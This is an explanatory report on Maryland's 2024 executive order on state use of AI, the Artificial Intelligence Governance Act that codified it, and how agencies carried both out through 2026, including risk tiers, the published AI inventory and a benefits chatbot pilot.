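# Maryland's 2024 executive order on artificial intelligence in state government

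## What the governor ordered in January 2024

Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 01.01.2024.02 on 8 January 2024. The order, *Catalyzing the Responsible and Productive Use of Artificial Intelligence in Maryland State Government*, sets six principles for state agencies' use of artificial intelligence (AI) and creates the AI Subcabinet, a group of department heads and senior officials who must put the principles into practice. It binds the executive branch, meaning the departments and offices under the governor and the people who work in them. It does not regulate private companies, although firms that sell AI to the state may find its principles in their contracts.

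Moore justified the order at a press conference by saying that AI had already arrived and that he wanted the state to prepare for it rather than react to it (StateScoop, *Maryland governor announces major tech overhaul for state government, including AI order*, 2024). Katie Savage, the state's secretary of information technology, added that she wanted agencies to take one coherent approach.

Savage runs the Department of Information Technology (DoIT), which does much of the work under the order. DoIT writes and enforces technology policy for state government. It became a department in 2008, and the governor appoints its secretary with the Senate's consent, according to the Maryland State Archives. Its authority does not cover the state's public universities, which are the largest exception, or the port and stadium agencies. DoIT had begun adding staff for AI before the order. In a 2023 reorganization,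 Nishant Shah became the state's first Senior Advisor for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, and his duties included ethical guidelines and pilots, according to the Office of the Governor of Maryland's announcement, *Governor Moore Announces Major Action to Rebuild State Government*.

### What a Maryland executive order can do

The definition of an executive order in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Government § 3-401* covers emergency orders and orders that adopt guidelines or rules of conduct for state employees and agencies, set up a unit such as a task force, or change how the executive branch is organized. The AI order fits this definition because its principles are guidelines for agencies and the Subcabinet is a new unit.

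The governor's power to issue orders is broad within the executive branch. In *McCulloch v. Glendening*, Chief Judge Bell (1997) upheld an order by Governor Parris Glendening that gave state workers limited collective bargaining rights. Writing for Maryland's highest court, Bell relied on the state constitution, which vests executive power in the governor, and on statutes that let the governor supervise and direct the branch's officers and units. He also cited a 1991 case in which the court had allowed a governor to use an executive order to lengthen most state employees' working week to 40 hours without extra pay. A governor with that power can presumably also require agencies to report their AI systems by a given date, so the soft parts of the AI order were Moore's choice.

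An executive order's weakness is that it may not last. The statutory definition includes amendments and rescissions, so a governor can undo an order by issuing another. The Office of the Governor of Maryland's *Executive Orders* list shows that Moore declared a "State of Preparedness" on 9 January 2024 and rescinded it on 21 January. Successors can also rescind old orders in bulk. Governor Larry Hogan rescinded 72 at once, as the Office of the Governor of Maryland announced in *Governor Larry Hogan Rescinds 72 Executive Orders* (2016). More than half dealt with boards or commissions, many of them long inactive. One order from 1970 had created a Science Advisory Council that last met in 1996.

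Glendening took the matter to the legislature in 1999 because he wanted a firmer basis for bargaining than his own order, which later governors could change or revoke, as Judge Wilner (2004) explained in *Ehrlich v. State Employees Union*. Wilner also pointed out that the order had never limited Glendening's own discretion.

An order can gain the force of law in one situation. Under Article II of the Maryland State Archives' *Constitution of Maryland*, a governor must send an order to the General Assembly, the state legislature, if it reorganizes the executive branch in a way that conflicts with existing law or creates a new government program. The governor must do this within the first ten days of a regular session, and the order becomes law unless either house votes it down within fifty days. Moore did not use this procedure for the AI order, which only set up a coordinating group among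 existing offices.

### The announcement

Moore and Savage presented the order in Annapolis with three other measures, which the Office of the Governor of Maryland described in *Governor Moore Announces Action to Transform Maryland Executive Branch Digital Services* (2024). One was the Maryland Digital Service, an in-house team of designers, researchers and engineers at DoIT. The others were the state's first digital accessibility policy and a cybersecurity task force that brought together DoIT and the military and emergency management departments.

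The legislature was due to open its annual 90-day session two days later, according to Fox 5 DC's *Gov. Wes Moore signs executive order for ethical AI use in Maryland*. Moore said he looked forward to working with lawmakers on AI legislation. But Savage told reporters that the four measures needed no legislation and already had a budget, according to The Baltimore Banner.

Senator Katie Fry Hester, who co-chaired the legislature's joint committee on cybersecurity and information technology, was already planning her own AI bills. She liked the six principles and called the announcement "vision setting". But the order had no timeline or budget, and she remarked in Maryland Matters' *Moore announces focus on AI, updating state computer systems* that things with both tend to move faster in Annapolis. Hester estimated that replacing the state's old computer systems would cost billions of dollars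 over ten years. The state had budgeted an average of $65.3 million a year for such work between fiscal 2015 and 2024, and none of that was for AI.

The order also did not specify how the government intended to use AI, according to a summary of a *Washington Post* article in *Maryland governor signs executive order guiding AI use* (2024), a post by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The order set up a process for finding uses and left the choice of uses for later. Maryland Matters listed other open questions, including what data AI tools might collect from residents, how the state would inform them, and what police might do with the technology.

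### Definitions and principles

The order takes its definition of AI from federal law, which describes AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and a statistical model that flags suspicious tax returns, and it sets no threshold for how powerful or consequential a system must be. The order separately defines generative AI as AI that produces new content such as text or images, and uses the term again in its provisions on staff training.

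The six principles follow.

| Principle | What it commits the state to |
|---|---|
| Fairness and equity | Agencies must take into account that AI systems can perpetuate harmful biases, and must act to reduce that risk. |
| Innovation | The state will explore ways to improve its services with AI. |
| Privacy | Agencies should protect privacy from the design stage onward and handle data securely and lawfully. |
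| Safety, security and resiliency | The state will adopt good practice for finding and reducing safety risks, and will look for AI tools that can withstand threats. |
| Validity and reliability | The state should have ways to check that AI systems work as intended and give accurate results. |
| Transparency, accountability and explainability | Agencies should document and disclose their use of AI, and should be able to explain its outputs, with human oversight. |

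In the passages that Fox 5 DC quoted, the order is firmer about bias, which agencies "must" take into account, than about privacy rights, which "should be preserved by design". An agency that buys software to screen job applicants has to take steps against bias, but the order does not specify which steps or how much remaining bias is acceptable. One department could run a full statistical audit, another could ask the vendor a few questions, and both could claim to have followed the principle.

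### The Subcabinet and its action plan

The AI Subcabinet promotes the principles across state government, advises the governor on AI, and coordinates agencies' work by recommending policies, setting priorities and forming working groups. The secretary of information technology chairs the subcabinet.

All ten members of the subcabinet serve because of the posts they hold. In October 2025, the Maryland State Archives' *Governor's Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet* listed the chair alongside the secretaries of budget and management, commerce, general services and labor; the director of the Governor's Office of Homeland Security; the state's chief data, information security and privacy officers; and the Senior Advisor for Responsible AI. These officials handle the state's money, purchasing, workforce and data. The list does not include the secretaries of health and human services, whose departments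 make many of the decisions that affect residents most directly.

The Subcabinet's main task is to write an AI action plan that phases in the principles. At a minimum, the plan has to do four things:

- Define a path to policies, standards, contracts and playbooks that keep the AI tools the state buys in line with the principles.
- Develop an approach and a timeline for building risk-based assessments of AI tools into state processes.
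- Move toward continuous monitoring, so that officials can see whether a tool still meets the principles after the state has started to use it.
- Provide for continuing legal analysis of how AI affects existing laws, policies and regulations.

Monitoring matters because an AI system can pass a review when an agency buys it and perform worse later, for instance if the people or documents it handles have changed. But the order only calls for the plan to "move towards" monitoring and does not require any agency to monitor a system in the meantime.

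The order points the Subcabinet to outside guidance on method and names the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST released the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by organizations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes four functions. "Govern" covers an organization's policies and responsibilities and applies across the other three functions, which deal with particular systems. An organization "maps" a system's context and risks, "measures" those risks, and "manages" them by deciding how to respond.

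Maryland's principles closely resemble NIST's list of characteristics of trustworthy AI, which includes validity, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. Only Maryland's innovation principle has no counterpart on that list.

The order treats the framework as one source to draw on and acknowledges that standards for governing AI are still developing. Agencies therefore do not have to follow the framework step by step, and changes to it do not automatically change Maryland's principles. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0 as under revision, but Maryland's fairness principle stands whatever the revision changes.

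### Staff, studies and pilots

The rest of the order aims to build the state's ability to use AI. The Subcabinet is to find, evaluate and offer training for state workers, particularly on generative AI. It is also to explore ways for people from universities and industry to work for the state on short, targeted projects. Savage told StateScoop at the time that state government lacked product managers, data scientists and engineers, among others.

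The order also directs the Subcabinet to oversee studies of areas where AI may have a large effect on Maryland, such as the workforce, economic development and security. The resulting recommendations go to the governor and the General Assembly. The studies cover AI's effects on the whole state, not just the agencies' own use of it, but the order gives the Subcabinet no power to act on the findings outside government.

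DoIT must evaluate the infrastructure that the state would need to test AI safely, and help agencies choose possible uses and run pilots and proofs of concept. A proof of concept is a small real-world test of a product or technology before the state decides on full use. The Department of General Services, which handles much of the state's purchasing, must work with DoIT on a repeatable playbook for buying and running such tests within state law. Savage said the pilots and studies were meant to let the state "learn and iterate". DoIT works with "interested agencies", and the order does not require any department to run a pilot.

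### How much the text compels

Most of the order's firm duties involve planning and fall on a few central bodies. The Subcabinet must produce an action plan, DoIT must evaluate testing infrastructure, and General Services must write a playbook. Other agencies must cooperate with the Subcabinet, but the order does not immediately require them to file any forms or switch off any systems.

The order sets no deadlines, even for the action plan, which must include a timeline for risk assessments. It also provides no budget and no penalties. If an agency ignores the principles, the governor can enforce them only through ordinary authority over the people who run it, so enforcement depends on the governor's continued interest.

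The order does not ban any use of AI, in policing or elsewhere. It calls for risk-based assessments but does not define high risk. A chatbot that answers questions about park hours and a system that flags benefit claims for fraud therefore start under the same general principles, even though a mistake by the fraud system could leave a family without income.

Flexible principles had advantages in a first order. They let the Subcabinet adjust as it learned. Savage said that Maryland was at the "starting line", and a detailed rulebook from officials with little experience of the technology might soon have become outdated. But the order contains so few checkable requirements that an outsider could not use it to tell whether an agency was complying.

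The order's transparency principle calls for agencies to document and disclose their use of AI clearly and regularly, but the order does not specify a list, a format, a publication date or an office responsible for publishing anything. The duty to compile an inventory of the state's AI systems, often attributed to the order, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which the legislature passed later in 2024. Detailed rules for agencies came only with DoIT's Responsible AI Policy in May 2025.

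## How the legislature wrote the order into law in 2024

Senator Hester introduced Senate Bill 818 on 2 February 2024, less than four weeks after Moore signed the order. The bill became the Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 (the 2024 Act), which established the AI Subcabinet in statute and gave state agencies duties with deadlines. A governor can rescind the order but cannot repeal the 2024 Act without the legislature.

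### Passage

Hester had started work well before the order. In the summer of 2023, she worked with a University of Maryland center to research how other states governed AI, Yelin told the Senate committee in *Favorable with Amendments* (2024). The joint committee she co-chaired then held more than 12 hours of hearings on AI between sessions, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Testimony in Support of SB818* (2024).

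No legislator voted against the bill on the floor. The Senate passed it 45–0 on 15 March and the House passed it 136–0 on 4 April, according to the official history in the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate accepted the House's amendments the next day, again by 45–0. Moore signed the bill on 9 May, and it took effect on 1 July. Delegate Jazz Lewis had sponsored a matching House bill, which passed the House 137–0 but did not get past the Senate's rules committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024).

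Most witnesses supported the bill or wanted changes to it. Nishant Shah, the state's AI adviser, asked for amendments in the Senate on behalf of the Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT), according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2024). Three weeks later, DoIT backed the amended bill in its letter to the House committee, *Senate Bill 818* (2024). The consumer group Economic Action Maryland also wrote in favor in its *Testimony to the Senate Education Energy and the Environment Committee* (2024), as did the Maryland Catholic Conference. One person registered against the bill in the Senate but submitted no testimony.

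### What the Act took from the order

The Act's opening recitals are nearly identical to the order's. Five concern automated systems and cover safety, discrimination, data privacy, explanation and human alternatives, the same five subjects as the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Recitals explain why a legislature acted and do not bind agencies.

The Act's binding sections carry over the Subcabinet, its action plan and the work on pilots. The order put nine officials on the Subcabinet, according to BABL AI's *Maryland Governor Issues Executive Order to Promote Responsible Use of AI*, and the Act added the chief information security officer. The Act also lets the governor appoint any other member of the Executive Council (the cabinet), so Moore could add the health or human services secretary without new legislation.

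The codified section in FindLaw (2025) also makes the Subcabinet responsible for overseeing the AI inventory, impact assessments, the monitoring of high-risk AI and agencies' compliance with state policy. The order had only called for a plan to move toward monitoring. The introduced bill repeated the order's training provisions, which covered courses for state workers and short projects for outside experts, but the final text only requires the Subcabinet to promote AI "knowledge, skills, and talent".

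The Act does not list the order's six principles. They still depend on the order, so a later governor could withdraw them and leave the Subcabinet in place.

### What counts as high-risk AI

Most of the new duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-801* (2025) defines high-risk AI as AI that is a risk to individuals or communities, and leaves DoIT to define it further by regulation in consultation with the Subcabinet. Two categories always count:

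- **Rights-impacting AI** produces output on which someone bases a decision or action that is significantly likely to affect people's privacy, civil rights or liberties, equal opportunities, or ability to get critical resources.
- **Safety-impacting AI** has the potential to significantly affect the safety of human life, well-being or critical infrastructure.

A tool that screens applications for public benefits is clearly rights-impacting AI, because its output helps determine who gets money for food or rent. A chatbot that tells people whether they are likely to qualify is harder to classify. It doesn't determine who gets benefits, but someone who gets a wrong answer may never apply.

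The regulations should settle cases like this, but the Act sets no deadline for them. The lack of a deadline also affects impact assessments, which the Act defines only as assessments made under DoIT's regulations. The Act does not specify what an assessment must examine, who must carry it out or what result would count against using a system.

### The new duties

DoIT had to adopt policies on high-risk AI by 1 December 2024 and publish them within 45 days of adopting them. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-804* (2025) requires the policies to cover how agencies buy, deploy and keep assessing high-risk systems, and to guide agencies on privacy and legal compliance when they buy one. The policies must also ensure that "adequate guardrails" govern an agency's use of any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk, though the Act does not define "adequate".

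The policies are enforced mainly through a limit on what agencies can buy and deploy. Since 1 July 2025, an agency may not buy or deploy a new system that uses AI unless the system complies with the policies, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-805* (2025). The limit covers all AI, so even a new low-risk chatbot must meet any rules DoIT sets for it.

Each agency also had to send DoIT an inventory of its high-risk systems by 1 December 2025, and must do so "regularly" thereafter. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* (2025) lists what each entry must contain:

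- the system's name and, if an outside company supplied it, the vendor
- its capabilities, purpose and intended uses
- whether it makes decisions independently or informs decisions by others
- whether it had an impact assessment before deployment
- a summary of the most recent assessment's results.

DoIT must publish a combined statewide inventory on its website. It must leave out information likely to compromise a system's security, but give that information to the governor, legislators or law enforcement on request. The first inventory was due a year before the first deadline for impact assessments, so it could comply with the Act and still contain little information about risk.

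Agencies must also inventory their data every year, including data used in AI. That duty began on 1 December 2024, a year before the one for AI systems.

Under the Act, DoIT's policies must require the department to notify people it determines were affected by a high-risk AI system and to advise them on any available ways to opt out. This duty begins only when someone notifies DoIT that the system may have harmed a person or group. The Act does not give those people a right to refuse the use of AI. A family that loses benefits because of a faulty score might not know that software was involved, and the Act does not require the agency to tell them beforehand.

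The Act sets no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline or files a poor inventory. Its deadlines and required documents make compliance easier to check than under the order, but the governor, DoIT and the Subcabinet are still mainly responsible for enforcement.

### One tool, three purchase dates

The deadline for assessing the impact of a high-risk system, such as a tool that screens benefit applications, depends on when the agency bought it.

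| Date of purchase | Impact assessment due | Does the bar on non-compliant new systems apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 July 2027 | No |
| January 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Yes |
| March 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Yes |

Agencies have until July 2027 to assess systems they bought before 1 February 2026, but only until the end of 2026 to assess those bought on or after that date.

The bar starts on a different date, 1 July 2025, and covers only new systems. The tool from 2023 was already running by then, so the department can keep using it without showing that it meets the conditions for a new purchase. The tool must still appear in the inventory, and it could screen applications for about four years before its first assessment under the Act is due. The Act does not define "new", so it is unclear whether a major upgrade would bring an old tool under the bar.

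The tool bought in March could also operate for months without an assessment, unless DoIT's policies require one sooner. A tool bought in 2027 could not meet the end-of-2026 deadline, but the Act's separate requirement for "regular" assessments would cover it, at intervals that the Subcabinet decides.

### Who is partly exempt

The Act applies to the executive branch, not to the courts, the legislature or local governments. Within that branch, it largely exempts the attorney general, the comptroller and the treasurer. Voters elect the first two and the legislature elects the treasurer, so none of them works for the governor. They do not have to file inventories with DoIT, but FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-802* (2025) gave them until 1 June 2025 to adopt policies on high-risk AI that are "functionally compatible" with DoIT's.

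The law covers public universities and Baltimore City Community College when they use AI to run their institutions, for example in admissions or hiring. This goes beyond DoIT's general authority, which does not cover the universities. AI used solely for research or academic purposes is exempt, but the institutions had to adopt compatible policies for high-risk academic uses by 1 June 2025 and must report those uses to DoIT each year, starting on 1 September 2025.

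The exemption for academic work was not in the introduced bill. The University System of Maryland, in *Senate Bill 818* (2024), supported the bill with an amendment and stressed how much its 12 universities differ in their approach to education. The Senate added the exemption a week after the hearing.

### How the bill changed

The Maryland General Assembly's text of the bill as introduced was broader than the final Act, and its deadlines were much tighter.

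| Subject | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | An act likely to cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact, or to harm health, safety or well-being | AI that is a risk to individuals or communities, including rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI |
| AI inventories | All AI systems, by 1 December 2024 and annually thereafter | High-risk systems, by 1 December 2025 and "regularly" thereafter |
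| Publication | Every agency's inventory | One combined statewide inventory |
| First impact assessments | 1 February 2025 | 31 December 2026 or 1 July 2027, depending on the purchase date |
| Aim of DoIT's policies | Ensure that no agency's use of AI is high-risk | Ensure that adequate guardrails govern the use of AI |
| Bar from 1 July 2025 | All non-compliant systems that agencies buy or implement | New non-compliant systems that agencies buy or deploy |
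| Optional yearly funding | Up to $3 million | No amount |

The most important change was to the aim of the policies. Read literally, the first version would have kept agencies from using any AI likely to harm someone's well-being, which might have ruled out many tools for policing or benefits. The Act allows agencies to use high-risk AI but regulates how they use it.

The legislature also removed a requirement that agencies assess the likely impact of every AI system before using it. These assessments would have caught problems before they affected anyone, but agencies would also have had to do them for trivial tools. The Act could have kept the requirement only for high-risk systems. Instead, it just requires the inventory to record whether a system was assessed before use.

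Narrowing the inventory saved agencies work but gave outsiders less information. If a department wrongly decides that a system is low-risk, the system can stay off the public list, and residents then have no entry to challenge.

The Senate's version set earlier deadlines than the final Act. Its ban would have started on 1 January 2025, and systems bought from February 2025 onward would have needed assessments by the end of that year. The House delayed the ban to July and the assessments by a year. It also cut long lists of examples, including government benefits, housing, credit and elections, from the Senate's definitions and left more for DoIT to settle by regulation.

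### Buying a test before buying a system

The Act created a competitive purchasing method for proofs of concept, which lets an agency invite several vendors to submit proposals for a test. The method covers any good, service or technology, not just AI. The agency's head must approve the test first, then the secretary of information technology. Under the codified section in FindLaw (2025), the secretary may approve the test if the agency has or can get the staff and expertise to manage it and agrees to update DoIT regularly.

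The introduced bill would have gone further. It would have let an agency include an option to move straight from a successful test to full use, and exempted tests worth less than $1 million from oversight by the Board of Public Works. The board, made up of the governor, the comptroller and the treasurer, approves major state contracts.

In *Favorable with Amendments Testimony for Senate Bill 818* (2024), Comptroller Brooke Lierman and Treasurer Dereck Davis asked for amendments. They accepted the need for faster purchasing but stressed their commitment to the board's oversight and its work to promote minority-owned businesses. The final Act dropped both the exemption and the option. A vendor that ran a successful test could bid for the larger contract but had to compete for it.

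That made the method less open to favoritism but slower, and the legislature later reversed part of it. Since 1 June 2026, the Maryland General Assembly's *State Procurement* (2026) has allowed agencies to run the test and award the contract for full use as phases of a single procurement.

### Money and further study

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) estimated that the Senate's version would cost the state's general fund at least $1.8 million in fiscal 2025 and $1.9 million a year after that. DoIT accounted for $1.7 million of the first year's cost, including $1.5 million for outside consultants, because state salaries were too low to attract senior AI experts. The rest would pay for a procurement officer at General Services. Universities would probably need more than $1 million a year in addition to these amounts.

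These figures were uncertain because nobody knew how much AI the state used. Most agencies told the legislature's analysts that the bill would have little or no effect on them because they had no AI systems. Several others expected DoIT to do their inventories and assessments. The analysts wrote that they lacked the technical expertise to verify the agencies' estimates.

The Act provides no money. The introduced bill provided that the governor "may" include $3 million in the budget for partnerships and contracts, but that clause is absent from the codified law. The law directs the governor to give the Subcabinet "sufficient resources" without specifying an amount.

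The Act also required two reports from the Subcabinet. The bill as introduced would have required findings and recommendations on 11 subjects by 1 December 2024. The Act kept that date but required a roadmap instead, a plan for studying AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice, schools and elections, with priorities and a timeline. The second report, due by 1 December 2025, had to cover whether the Subcabinet was sufficient to achieve the state's AI goals and whether a department or independent unit should replace it.

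## How the state carried it out, 2024 to 2026

Maryland began using and reviewing AI before it had formal rules. The Governor's AI Subcabinet's *2025 Maryland AI Enablement Strategy & AI Study Roadmap* (2025; "the 2025 roadmap") reports that in 2024 the Subcabinet and DoIT issued interim guidelines on generative AI, collected a first statewide inventory and arranged free AI courses for state workers. They also drafted a first version of the intake process, DoIT's review of software and AI that an agency wants to buy, build or change. The state ran early proofs of concept at the Department of the Environment, on its open data website and on MD THINK, the computing platform behind Maryland's benefit programs.

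The inventory was not yet public in May 2025, when DoIT's *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy Implementation Guidance* (2025) advised agencies to check it "once published".

### The 2025 roadmap

The Subcabinet sent the roadmap to the legislature on 14 January 2025, about six weeks after the Act's deadline, according to *AI Strategy & Study Roadmap Submitted to the Maryland General Assembly* (2025), a post on Conduit Street, the Maryland Association of Counties' blog. Nishant Shah, the state's AI adviser, said the work had involved about two months of meetings with department heads, academics, companies and community organizers (StateScoop, *Maryland's 2025 AI roadmap targets 12 'critical domains' for growth*, 2025).

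The roadmap set five aims for 2025:

- Build a formal review of AI into the state's existing software intake and purchasing.
- Improve the state's data, including standards for which datasets are ready for AI.
- Run more experiments and help agencies turn the successful ones into permanent services.
- Raise the state's "AI IQ" through courses, a Data Academy and placements for students and researchers.
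- Study AI in 12 areas that the Act had named.

The Subcabinet described the state's use of AI as "relatively minimal" and its risk management as sufficient so far. Most agencies had told the legislature's analysts much the same in 2024. But officials may not have known how much AI their staff used. The inventory that DoIT later published lists plans by two departments, including DoIT, to find out which employees were using ChatGPT.

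Each study had a lead agency and a timetable.

| Study area | Lead | Main result planned |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Labor; Budget and Management; Higher Education Commission | Recommendations by December 2025 |
| Critical infrastructure | Governor's Office of Homeland Security | Guidelines by September 2025 |
| Local schools | Education | Guidelines in fall 2025, recommendations by December |
| Health care and human services | Health; Human Services | Published findings by December 2025 |
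| Cybersecurity | DoIT | Risk framework and pilots by December 2025 |
| Economic development | Commerce | Economic impact report by December 2025 |
| Data privacy | DoIT | Recommendations and training by December 2025 |
| Criminal justice | The courts' information systems office | Work throughout 2025 |
| Public safety | State Police; Governor's Office of Homeland Security | Work throughout 2025 |
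| Licensed occupations | Labor; Health | Recommendations by December 2025 |
| Elections | State Board of Elections | Analysis of reports of election misinformation by December 2025 |
| Procurement | General Services; DoIT | Work throughout 2025 |

Under the Act, the criminal justice plan was to cover whether and how the justice system should use AI, and with what safeguards. The plan listed a narrower set of tasks, which were guidance for the courts, interviews about public-facing services, and tests of chatbots and automated clerical work. None dealt specifically with software that informs decisions on bail, sentencing or parole.

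### What became of the studies

Several agencies missed the December 2025 target. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026), they were still submitting findings in February 2026 to DoIT and the governor's office, which would decide how to use them as "internal strategy". At a Senate hearing that month, DoIT promised "more soon" in its *Briefing on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The labor department's slides for the same hearing listed its workforce analysis and surveys of licensed occupations as ongoing.

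Schools are the one area with a clear public result. The state education department published AI guidance, and local school systems then had 120 days to adopt policies. Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026) gives September 2026 as the expected deadline for most systems, which suggests the guidance came out around May. There is little public record of the other studies.

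The workforce study is the most obvious gap. When a reporter asked Moore in September 2026 about his plan for workers who might lose their jobs to AI, he spoke of guardrails and community involvement but identified no specific framework for protecting them, according to WBFF's *Moore says Marylanders have reason to be concerned about AI* (2026). In a separate project, the State Innovation Team estimated that 39.6% of Maryland's workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. The team called the work preliminary, and it measured whether AI could do the tasks, not whether employers would cut the jobs.

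The Act required only plans for these studies, so the Subcabinet set the December deadline itself. But the order requires recommendations from such studies to go to the legislature as well as the governor, so using the findings only as internal strategy would not comply.

### The Responsible AI Policy

DoIT issued the Responsible AI Policy on 23 May 2025, almost six months after the Act's deadline for policies on high-risk AI. Agencies then had just over five weeks to prepare before the Act's ban on non-compliant new systems took effect on 1 July.

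DoIT's *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy* (2025) covers every AI system that an executive agency uses or is considering, and extends to contractors and volunteers. Its seven principles are human-centered design, security and safety, privacy, transparency, equity, accountability, and effectiveness. The order has six principles. DoIT split the order's combined principle of transparency, accountability and explainability in two, and renamed validity and reliability as effectiveness. It also made innovation one consideration under human-centered design instead of a separate principle. Human-centered design also calls for agencies to evaluate how a service affects the public.

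To apply these principles, the policy requires each agency to appoint an AI lead to guide projects from idea to use. Agencies must also obtain technical documents about their systems, hold contractors to the policy, report incidents to the state, and add each use of AI to the inventory once it is live.

### How intake works

An agency starts by filing a ticket with DoIT. In it, the agency explains what problem the AI would address, why the project is worthwhile, how it will measure success and how risky it thinks the system is. DoIT suggests that staff paste its template into Gemini, Google's AI model, and have Gemini write the ticket.

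The agency first judges the risk, and DoIT then reviews the proposal. For a high-risk system, the agency must also complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and a privacy assessment. DoIT may approve the project, ask for changes, or require a proof of concept first.

| Risk tier | Examples | Usual data | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Unlawful mass surveillance; social scoring | Any | The agency may not use the system. |
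| High | Tools that decide eligibility for benefits or recommend suspects | Level 3 (confidential) or 4 (restricted) | Assessment before deployment, safeguards and continuing monitoring |
| Limited | Public question-and-answer chatbots; internal dashboards | Mostly Level 2 (internal) | Intake, disclosure and basic testing |
| Minimal | Spam filters; grammar checkers | Mostly Level 1 (public) | Standard intake, with no special AI approval |

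The data levels come from the state's general rules for classifying information by sensitivity. Under the policy, confidential or restricted data makes a system high-risk whatever the system does, although the guidance calls such data only a likely sign of high risk. A tool that summarizes people's medical records may therefore need the same assessment as one that decides who gets Medicaid. A system that uses public data can also be high-risk. DoIT's example is software that predicts crime and assigns police, because it could lead to over-policing of particular communities.

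These rules are stricter than the Act in some respects. DoIT requires an assessment before deployment, whereas the Act would let an agency use some new tools for months without one. DoIT also wants agencies to reassess high-risk systems at least once a year. Intake covers modified uses of AI as well as new ones, so a major upgrade to an old tool should trigger a review, though an old tool that nobody changes can still miss intake.

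### Bans and exceptions

Unlike the order, the policy prohibits some uses of AI, including social scoring, manipulating people's behavior, and secretly identifying people in real time by their faces or irises. It also bans "emotion analysis," which it defines as using computer vision to classify expressions, movements or language by emotion or sentiment.

Some of these bans are narrower than they sound. The biometric ban covers live identification without a person's knowledge or meaningful consent, so it does not clearly cover a later search of stored footage. The ban on fully automated decisions applies only to uses that already pose an unacceptable risk, so it adds little. The wording on emotion is awkward, because computer vision analyzes images, not language. GovTech's *Maryland Expands AI Integration Across State Government* reports that agencies have used Gemini to analyze sentiment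 in data. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how literally one reads it.

An agency must stop using a system that no longer provides "a positive utility", for instance because a change in its use has made the risk unacceptable. But the agency head may grant an exception after a thorough review and need only inform the Subcabinet. If a sudden stop would seriously disrupt services, the agency may also keep them going while it presents a plan to fix the problem. Read literally, the first exception would let an agency head keep an unacceptable-risk system running without anyone else's approval, even though the policy elsewhere bans such systems. The agency must still notify the people affected and let them opt out.

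### The missing regulations

DoIT does not appear to have adopted the regulations the Act calls for. Its guidance takes its description of high-risk AI from the Act and cites no regulation. The legislature's analysts mentioned no regulations when they described DoIT's work under the Act in early 2026. That omission is weak evidence, because they also left out the Responsible AI Policy.

The Act counts only impact assessments made under those regulations, so it is unclear whether DoIT's Algorithmic Impact Assessment would qualify. The first deadline is 31 December 2026. DoIT told a House committee in January that it planned to publish updated AI policies during the year.

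### The inventory as published

By February 2026 DoIT had published an AI inventory on the state's AI website. It includes more than the high-risk systems the Act covers. According to DoIT's *AI Inventory* page, the list ranges from automated note-taking to custom-built systems. DoIT plans to keep it current through intake and an annual review of the state's software.

The table in DoIT's *Maryland AI Use Cases* gives a system, a title and a short description for each entry. Most entries concern drafting, transcription or search. The entries for more than 20 agencies contain the same sentence about using Gemini for "general productivity enhancement". A few uses are more consequential, such as the state prosecutor's office using software to find unusual transactions in fraud investigations and public defenders using a separate tool to examine video and audio evidence.

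The table is an unreliable record of what the state is doing. Many entries describe what an agency "intends" to do, although the policy calls for listing a use only once it is live. The Department of Human Services, for example, intends to deploy a chatbot to answer questions about programs and applications. Other entries read like help-desk requests and do not describe a use of AI. In one, someone at the health department wants to turn off Gmail's AI features.

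The titles are often wrong too. "Predictive Healthcare Analytics" is a tool for transcribing public meetings, and "Financial Fraud Analysis" is a plan to count logins to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Among the State Highway Administration's entries, the writing aid Grammarly is titled "Geoengineering prediction", and a system that predicts groundwater depth is titled "Copilot". Someone may have misaligned the titles and rows while editing the table.

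No entry shows a risk tier or an impact assessment. Agencies may have reported them, because the Act requires DoIT to publish only a combined version of their submissions. But residents can't tell from the table which systems are high-risk or whether anyone assessed them. The State Police have no entry, although the roadmap had proposed recording law enforcement systems and their risk levels in an inventory. The force may have had nothing to report, or DoIT may have withheld its entries for security reasons, which the Act allows.

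A more recent DoIT page, *Systems and Software in Use*, lists more than 60 products with their vendors, but it doesn't add risk information either. It presents all the products as in use, yet the vendor is still "TBD" for four custom tools, including one for analyzing documents people submit when seeking benefits.

### Pilots and partnerships

The best-documented pilot is a chatbot for SUN Bucks, a program that helps families buy groceries for school-age children in the summer. The state launched the chatbot, which uses Anthropic's Claude, in English and Spanish in June 2025. By February 2026 it had served 17,000 users in 48,000 interactions, according to DoIT's Senate briefing.

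Shah told GovTech that the chatbot had answered correctly in 97% of scenarios in research by the state's benefits team. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 48,000 live conversations would have included a wrong answer. The state has not said how many users lost time or money because of a bad answer. The use-case table does not name the chatbot, even though it is the state's most prominent AI service.

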